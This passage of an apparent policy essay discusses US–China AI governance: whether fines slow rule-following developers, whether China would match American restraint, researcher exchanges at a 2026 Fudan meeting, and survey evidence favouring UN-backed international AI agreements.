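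ITIF objects that the companies paying fines and compliance costs also invest in frontier models and cloud infrastructure. This is true, and a large fine could reduce what a company spends on chips. But a company is fined only if it breaks the rules, so the threat of a fine doesn't slow down a developer that follows the rules.

### Would a rival match restraint?

In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. They may be right, but there is little evidence either way. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has limited the training of its own models, so the other has had almost no restraint to match. Their domestic rules are also weak evidence, because neither government wrote or dropped them in response to restraint by the other.

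American and Chinese researchers have kept in touch even though their governments don't coordinate regulation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026 where researchers from the American Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. Such meetings can produce shared definitions and tests, which an agreement would need, but the participants can't commit either government to anything.

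An international agreement on AI also seems to have public support. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China, to compare hypothetical agreements. Respondents preferred agreements with many members and some form of enforcement, and they liked proposals from the United Nations best. A Chinese or American proposal might therefore win more support abroad if the UN presented it.

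An American developer loses very little by publishing a safety plan, even if Chinese developers don't do the same. The fear that China wouldn't match American restraint therefore matters mainly for limits on training, which would need verification.
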